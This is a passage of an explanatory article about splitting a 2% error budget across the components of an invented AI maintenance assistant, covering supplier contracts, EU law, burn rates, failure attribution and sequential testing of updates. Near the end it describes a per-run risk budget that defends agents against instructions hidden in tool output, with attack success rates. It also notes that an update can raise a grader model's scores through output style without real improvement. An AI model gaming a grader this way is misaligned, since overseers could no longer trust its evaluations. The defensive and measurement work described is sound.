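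If an assumption turns out to be false, the supplier's evidence may no longer apply. Šljivo and colleagues find that the standard doesn't explain how to record and confirm assumptions systematically, so they propose using contracts to do it. Their example is software that moves a lifting arm to a set position and is reused in two construction machines. A strong contract must hold wherever the software is used. A weak one holds only in some settings, so it suits guarantees such as accuracy, which depends on the machine's physical properties. For a retriever sold to several factories, a strong contract could guarantee that every result carries the date of its manual. The 6% bound would belong in a weak contract because it depends on each factory's questions.

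The developer of a general model also built it without knowing the final system, but did not assume any requirements for writing work orders, so an integrator who buys access to the model has no list of them to confirm. The developer may not even know that the model is being used this way. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that suppliers may know about coming updates or new risks that the system's builder does not know about. An agent may also connect to an outside web service only at run time, when the service's operator does not know what the system is for.

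ISO 26262 has a separate route for existing parts that may not have been developed for reuse or under the standard. The buyer must qualify such a part before using it. A general model is closer to this kind of part, so the planner team should treat its model as untested, write the planner's requirements itself and test the model against them. It should also use a fixed model version if the supplier offers one. The integrator then has one agreement that covers both the planner and its model, and the planner team can't shift responsibility for a bad order to a model supplier that made no promise about the quality of orders.

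### Who should hold the reserve?

If every team adds its own safety allowance, the integrator can't see the total or move it to where it is needed. Separate allowances also add up to more than a shared one. In the earlier tests, the 95% bounds for the retriever, planner and wrapper added up to 11.4%. Pooling the same 36 failures in 500 requests gives a single 95% bound of about 9.4%, because all three components are unlikely to have failed less often than their true rates in the same test. The integrator should hold one shared allowance, and the teams should report their counts without adding their own.

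Spacecraft engineers budget mass similarly, though they keep margins for both individual equipment and the whole spacecraft. In early European mission studies, they typically add 5% to the estimated mass of off-the-shelf equipment, 10% if it needs changes and 20% if it is new. They then hold another 20% for the whole spacecraft. These margins shrink as the design settles and engineers can weigh real parts.

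The percentages don't carry over to error rates. A new instrument might turn out a fifth heavier than planned, but the overconfident planner in an earlier example made more than three times as many errors as its stated confidence implied. An integrator can still apply the principle that the reserve should depend on how much remains unknown.

The reserve can cover accepted wrong orders that no component's agreement covers. These include orders that go wrong even though every component kept its agreement, and orders for requests outside the input conditions. Before any tests, the size of the reserve is a matter of judgement. After testing, the integrator can set it to the 95% upper bound on such errors.

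| Graded requests | Errors outside the agreements | Reserve needed | Left for the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

With 500 graded requests, almost a third of the 2% budget stays in reserve even if nothing has gone wrong. If the next 500 include two uncovered errors, the integrator can't release any of it. The bounds apply only to the versions and request mix in the test, so a major change to any component is a reason to rebuild the reserve.

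### Padding, flattering numbers and blame

Teams have a reason to ask for generous limits, because a team that exceeds its limit gets into trouble, while one that stays far below it may gain nothing. The ARINC rule, as noted earlier, rewards teams that pad their estimates. Having the integrator run the tests removes much of the benefit of padding, because the division no longer depends on the teams' own estimates.

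If a team loses part of its error allocation whenever it improves its component, it may stop improving the component or stop reporting improvements. Robot planners can reclaim unused risk from a time step without this problem because no one has a reason to hide it. The integrator could let teams keep unused shares until an agreed review date, but some of the budget would then go unused.

Teams can also mislead without reporting anything false. A retriever team can count the first 20 results instead of the first five, a wrapper team can count calls instead of requests, and a verifier team can use planted errors that are easy to catch. An agreement that fixes the unit of failure prevents most of this, and a shared test set makes the figures comparable. But teams can tune their components to a test set they have seen. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that each miss 4% of requests and fail independently.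 In a test of 500 requests, the best version will typically miss about 12, or 2.4%. The integrator should give the teams one test set for practice and keep another hidden for the final test.

An outside supplier may object to such tests. Schnurr points out that suppliers may regard performance data as sensitive because disclosing it could affect competition. He suggests sharing this data directly under a confidentiality agreement and having a trusted third party check more sensitive material, such as internal procedures or security weaknesses. The integrator also has an incentive to blame a supplier when a deadline is close, so each team should be able to see and contest the graded requests that count against it.

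Contracts also give teams a rule for assigning blame. An error, such as a wrong torque setting in an order, counts against the first component that received what its contract assumed but did not deliver what the contract guaranteed.

| What the technicians find | Where the error counts |
|---|---|
| The current manual was in the index, but the retriever returned the wrong page | Retriever |
| The planner had the right page and copied the wrong number | Planner |
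| The current manual was never in the index | Reserve, until someone takes responsibility for the manuals |
| Every component kept its agreement | Reserve |

The verifier doesn't appear because its misses already enter the calculation as a multiplier. The rule is for accounting and can mislead a team deciding what to repair. If the retriever returns the wrong page for a request that the planner would have got wrong anyway, the rule assigns the failure to the retriever, even though a better retriever would not have helped.

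### What EU law requires from suppliers

The EU's AI Act will require a written agreement for some systems. Under the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have one with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

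A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what an existing system is for. Unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use, it must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The amendment also added AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement and introduced fines for breaching the supplier duties.

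Article 25 sets no error rate, confidence level or notice period. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying it, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. Shortly before the amendment became law, Schnurr proposed that a provider should be able to ask for more information about inputs that have more influence on the system's risks. An integrator could use the sensitivities calculated earlier to support such a request.

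Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Those suppliers would collect what they need from their own suppliers. This would spare a provider from negotiating with companies it can't identify, but it would leave gaps wherever an agent calls a web service without a contract. It would also suit large suppliers. Microsoft and other companies supported the series in which the paper appeared, although according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its content.

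The invented maintenance assistant would probably fall outside Article 25. Even if it counted as a safety component of a machine, the article wouldn't directly apply, because the amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't directly apply. Unless the assistant fell under a use listed in Annex III, its teams would have to write these duties into their own agreements.

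## Who has used up the budget, and when should it be divided again?

Once the invented maintenance assistant is in use, the integrator has to track how much of its 2% error budget remains. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running, count failures against the number allowed for the period and agree beforehand with the product's developers what to do when that allowance runs out. The developers can release new versions until the allowance is used up, and then they release only urgent fixes and work on reliability instead. Developers who want to release often therefore have a reason to prevent failures.

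### A month of work orders

With 10,000 requests a month, the assistant may produce 200 wrong orders. The burn rate is the share of the budget used so far, divided by the share of the period that has passed. If the assistant has produced 80 wrong orders after six days of a 30-day month, it has used 40% of its budget in 20% of the time:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{0.40}{0.20} = 2.$$

At that rate the budget runs out on day 15. The integrator and the four teams could agree to stop all updates except repairs when the burn rate reaches 2. Once the budget is used up, a technician could check every order until the end of the month. Checking 5,000 orders at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, so the teams might limit the checks to the kinds of request that had caused most of the errors.

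Chance also uses up some of the budget. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% would exceed 200 wrong orders in nearly half the months. To exceed that number in only about one month in 20, it would need a true error rate of about 1.8%.

### Errors that nobody reports

A failed web request usually produces an error code, so software can count it at once, but a wrong work order looks like a correct one until somebody notices the mistake. Suppose the budget allows 200 wrong orders a month, the assistant produces 300, and technicians report a quarter of them. The count shows 75 errors and 125 left in the budget, when the assistant is actually 100 over. A fall in reports could mean that the assistant has improved or that technicians have stopped checking.

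The integrator can estimate the true rate by having technicians grade a random sample that includes orders nobody has complained about. If 10 of 500 are wrong, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%, so the month's total could be from about 100 to more than 360 wrong orders. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would require grading about 3,000 orders, which would take 250 hours. A quarterly budget would be more practical for the assistant than a monthly one, and a daily burn rate would be mostly noise.

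A model can grade every order while people grade a small sample to correct the model's estimate of the error rate. *CENTRY*, the model for estimating AI risk mentioned earlier, describes this type of monitoring. Suppose the grading model marks 3% of all orders as wrong. In the sample of 500, it marks 14 as wrong and the technicians mark 10, so it overstates the error rate by 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 2.2%. The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the technicians disagree. If they disagree on eight of the 500 orders, the corrected estimate is only about 10% more precise than one from the technicians' sample alone.

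Either way, the integrator shouldn't recalculate an ordinary confidence interval every day and act the first time it crosses the limit. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so Lonkar recommends statistical methods designed for repeated checks, or fixed operational limits.

### Replaying a failed run

The number of wrong orders shows how much of the budget is gone, but not which component used it. The contract rule counts a wrong order against the first component that broke its guarantee, so someone has to find that component. One way is to restore the run to just before a suspected mistake, replace one part, and let the system continue. For example, the integrator could give the planner the right manual page and see whether the order comes out correct.

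Because a language model's output varies, one correct rerun is weak evidence. If the system fails in seven of ten unchanged replays but only one of ten with the right page, the wrong page was probably a cause.

The restored run must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Five copies restored from the same save always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. They differed because the save left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers restored that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

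The final grade was the same in every case, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model. Exact replay may not be possible with a model run by an outside supplier, in which case the integrator has to compare failure rates over many replays.

A replay can also test a situation that could never occur. If the planner's mistake created a duplicate order in the plant's database, the integrator has to restore the database as well as correct the planner's text. Otherwise, the replay combines the corrected text with a duplicate order left over from the mistake.

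Counting which components appear in failed runs is no substitute for replay. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's study of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the count gave almost no evidence about whether the route was more dangerous.

### Asking a model to find the decisive step

Replays take time, so researchers have tried giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts together spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were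 unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the records to current models without any special method. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) have a model identify which earlier steps each step relied on, check whether each agent used that information faithfully, and then pick the decisive step from the whole record. The table separates automatically generated systems, whose runs average nine steps, from a hand-built system, whose runs average 29.

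| Method | Agent, generated | Step, generated | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

The first three rows aren't strictly comparable with the last, because Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested on only 63 generated and 28 hand-built runs. With 28 runs, the difference between 35.7% and 39.3% is one run. Other methods reach similar levels. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy for agents and 50.0% for steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better step accuracy than the methods it compares against on both parts of Who&When, but weaker agent accuracy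 on some longer runs.

Planted errors are easier to find. The method from Guo and colleagues located 80.9% of the errors that researchers had inserted into runs of one system. In 636 of 811 runs, they had to remove log entries before testing because the entries revealed which step contained the planted error. An integrator who tests an attribution tool on planted errors will probably overrate it.

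Some models also contain more information about the failure than their answers show. Qwen 7B, a small open model, named the right step in at most 14% of the generated runs. Zheng and colleagues then used labelled failures to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it found the step in 48%. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which suppliers of hosted models rarely give.

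To charge an error to a budget, the integrator needs to know only which component caused it, so agent accuracy matters more than step accuracy. But errors charged to the wrong component may not cancel out. Suppose the retriever and the planner each caused 100 wrong orders. If the model attributes 40% of the retriever's errors to the planner and 10% of the planner's to the retriever, it charges 70 to the retriever and 130 to the planner. An integrator who has measured those two rates on replayed failures can correct the totals. If the retriever caused *R* of the 200 errors, the model should charge it with 0.6*R* + 0.1(200 − *R*). Setting this equal to 70 gives *R* = 100. This corrects only the totals, so a team that disputes a particular order still needs a replay.

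### Changes that void the split

The overall limit of 2% can stay the same for years. Its division among the components depends on measured error rates, which become outdated after several kinds of ordinary events.

| Event | What may no longer hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The component's error rate, the rates of later components, and the share of errors the verifier misses | Run both versions on the same requests, grade the finished orders, and remeasure the verifier on the new version's errors |
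| Rebuilt index | The retriever's miss rate and the planner's response to its results | Run the hidden retrieval questions, compare similarity scores with those from the old index, and grade a sample of orders |
| Changed tool | The wrapper's error rate | Repeat recorded calls, including empty results and timeouts, and compare the data with the plant's records |
| Changed request mix | Every average error rate | Recalculate the averages with the new mix and grade more of the requests that have become common |
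| New grading model | The estimate of how much budget is left | Compare its grades with technicians' grades on a fresh sample |

The retrieval failure described earlier lasted eleven days, and the index test could have caught it on the first day. Change notices between teams cover most of the events in the table, but nobody announces a change in what technicians ask, so the integrator has to watch for that by sorting a sample of requests each week.

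Dividing the budget again makes sense when a change is permanent and the old shares no longer fit. A failed test doesn't always require it. If the retriever's upper bound rises from 5.8% to 6.5%, for example, the integrator can cover the difference from the reserve or ask the team to restore the old index.

Some problems appear only in live use. Lonkar recommends giving a new version a small share of the requests first, with a stopping rule fixed in advance and a tested way to restore the old version. For the assistant, 5% of a month's traffic is 500 requests. That is enough to detect a version that gets 6% of orders wrong, but probably not one that gets 2.5% wrong. Restoring the old version doesn't undo work that technicians have already done on a machine.

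### Testing one version after another

A bad version can pass any test by luck. At 95% confidence, a version just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the teams submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

Lonkar's solution is to make each test stricter than the one before. In the simplest case, with one measure and perfect grading, test number *j* gets the share

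$$\alpha_j = \alpha \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

of the total permitted chance α. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never add up to more than α, however many tests there are. By the union bound, the chance that any bad version ever passes is then at most α. For a total of 5% and an error limit of 2%, the requirements are:

| Test | Permitted chance of passing a bad version | Requests needed without an error |
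|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 173 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 242 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 401 |
| 20th | 0.0076% | 470 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 629 |

The sample grows slowly, but good versions become less likely to pass. A version with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass the first test 42% of the time and the twentieth only 9% of the time. In practice, the integrator would use larger samples and allow a few errors.

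The numbering must never restart, even after a version fails or a team returns to an old one, because otherwise the team could keep trying at the generous early levels. Each version must be final before the integrator draws its test requests, and a version revised after a failed test needs new requests.

If each version is compared only with the one before it and may be one percentage point worse, five updates can make the system five points worse. Lonkar therefore compares each version with a fixed reference. Replacing the reference requires its own test, which uses another share of α, and that test's tolerance counts towards the total permitted decline.

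If a model does the grading, its errors matter too, because an update can change the style of the output in a way that raises its grade without making it better. Lonkar uses half of α to measure the gap between the grader and a trusted procedure, such as human review, separately for every version. In a simulation of 3,000 series of ten updates, the grader scored every update 0.25 too high, while harmful updates lowered true quality by 0.10 on the same scale. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of the series without the correction, and in none with it.

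The protection required many comparisons. With 5,000 for testing and another 5,000 for checking the grader, the corrected rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, depending on the grader's bias. It accepted all of them with 20,000 of each. For the assistant, 5,000 human comparisons of two orders each would take more than 800 hours. Lonkar hasn't tried the method on a real agent. Its bounds are deliberately cautious, so a version that needs fewer comparisons may be possible.

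An integrator who expects 12 updates a year could instead divide a 5% annual allowance equally among them, and each update would then have to complete 272 requests without an error. This is easier to plan, but it limits the risk only for one year at a time.

### Budgets within a single run

An agent that takes many steps can also have a budget for each run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one to defend agents against attacks such as instructions hidden in a tool's output. Fixed rules and a language model give each step a risk score, and the scores add up over the run. Before a step, the system samples several possible outputs, scores them, and takes a weighted average of the worst scores. If that average is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the run then stops. If the average is higher, the agent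 must choose another action, and after a few failed attempts the system ends the run with a safe reply.

Suppose a run has 8 points left and the system samples 20 outputs for the next step. Eighteen score 1 point each and the other two score 6 and 12. The overall average is 1.8, well under the 8 points left, but the two worst average 9, so the system rejects the step.

Pan and colleagues tested this on four models. On one benchmark, the average success rate of attacks fell from 76.9% to 45.2% when the attacker wrote directly to the agent, and from 48.6% to 29.7% when the attack came through a tool. These are reductions of about 41% and 39%, although the paper's text gives 48% and 70%. The agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as before. Without the shared budget, direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time instead of 48%.

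The budget is measured in points, so it doesn't limit the probability of harm. It also depends on accurate scores, so an attack wrongly scored as harmless uses up almost nothing. Even a correctly scored step can exceed the budget, because the check uses the average score of 9 and the worse output scores 12. Direct attacks still succeed 45% of the time, so a run that stays within its budget may be far from safe.

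*CENTRY* connects component budgets to a limit on the whole system. Its components are the system's datasets, hardware and models, with risks *R<sub>D</sub>*, *R<sub>H</sub>* and *R<sub>M</sub>* and budgets *B<sub>D</sub>*, *B<sub>H</sub>* and *B<sub>M</sub>*. If every component stays within its budget, then

$$R \le R_D + R_H + R_M + \varepsilon \le B_D + B_H + B_M + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is an allowance for interactions between components. *CENTRY* assumes that ε has a limit but doesn't measure it, and notes that complex systems may need an explicit estimate. Nor does it observe the component risks directly. A statistical model infers them from the system's behaviour, and the guarantee requires that model's estimates to be well calibrated.

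The paper gives a worked example with invented numbers but reports no experiments. In the example, a medical assistant gives an unusually confident answer without citing a source, and the model attributes this to the data with a rating of 0.977, far above the limit of 0.3. It then switches off a doubtful source and requires two approved ones to agree, which should lower the rating to 0.02. The example illustrates the calculation, but it can't show whether the model would correctly identify the component at fault in a real system.

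An assumed interaction term can easily be too small. After the retriever upgrade in the earlier example, the retriever and planner teams' reported error rates added up to 1.7 percentage points less than the true rate. If the integrator had allowed only 0.5 points for ε, both teams would have stayed within their budgets while the system exceeded its limit by 1.2 points.
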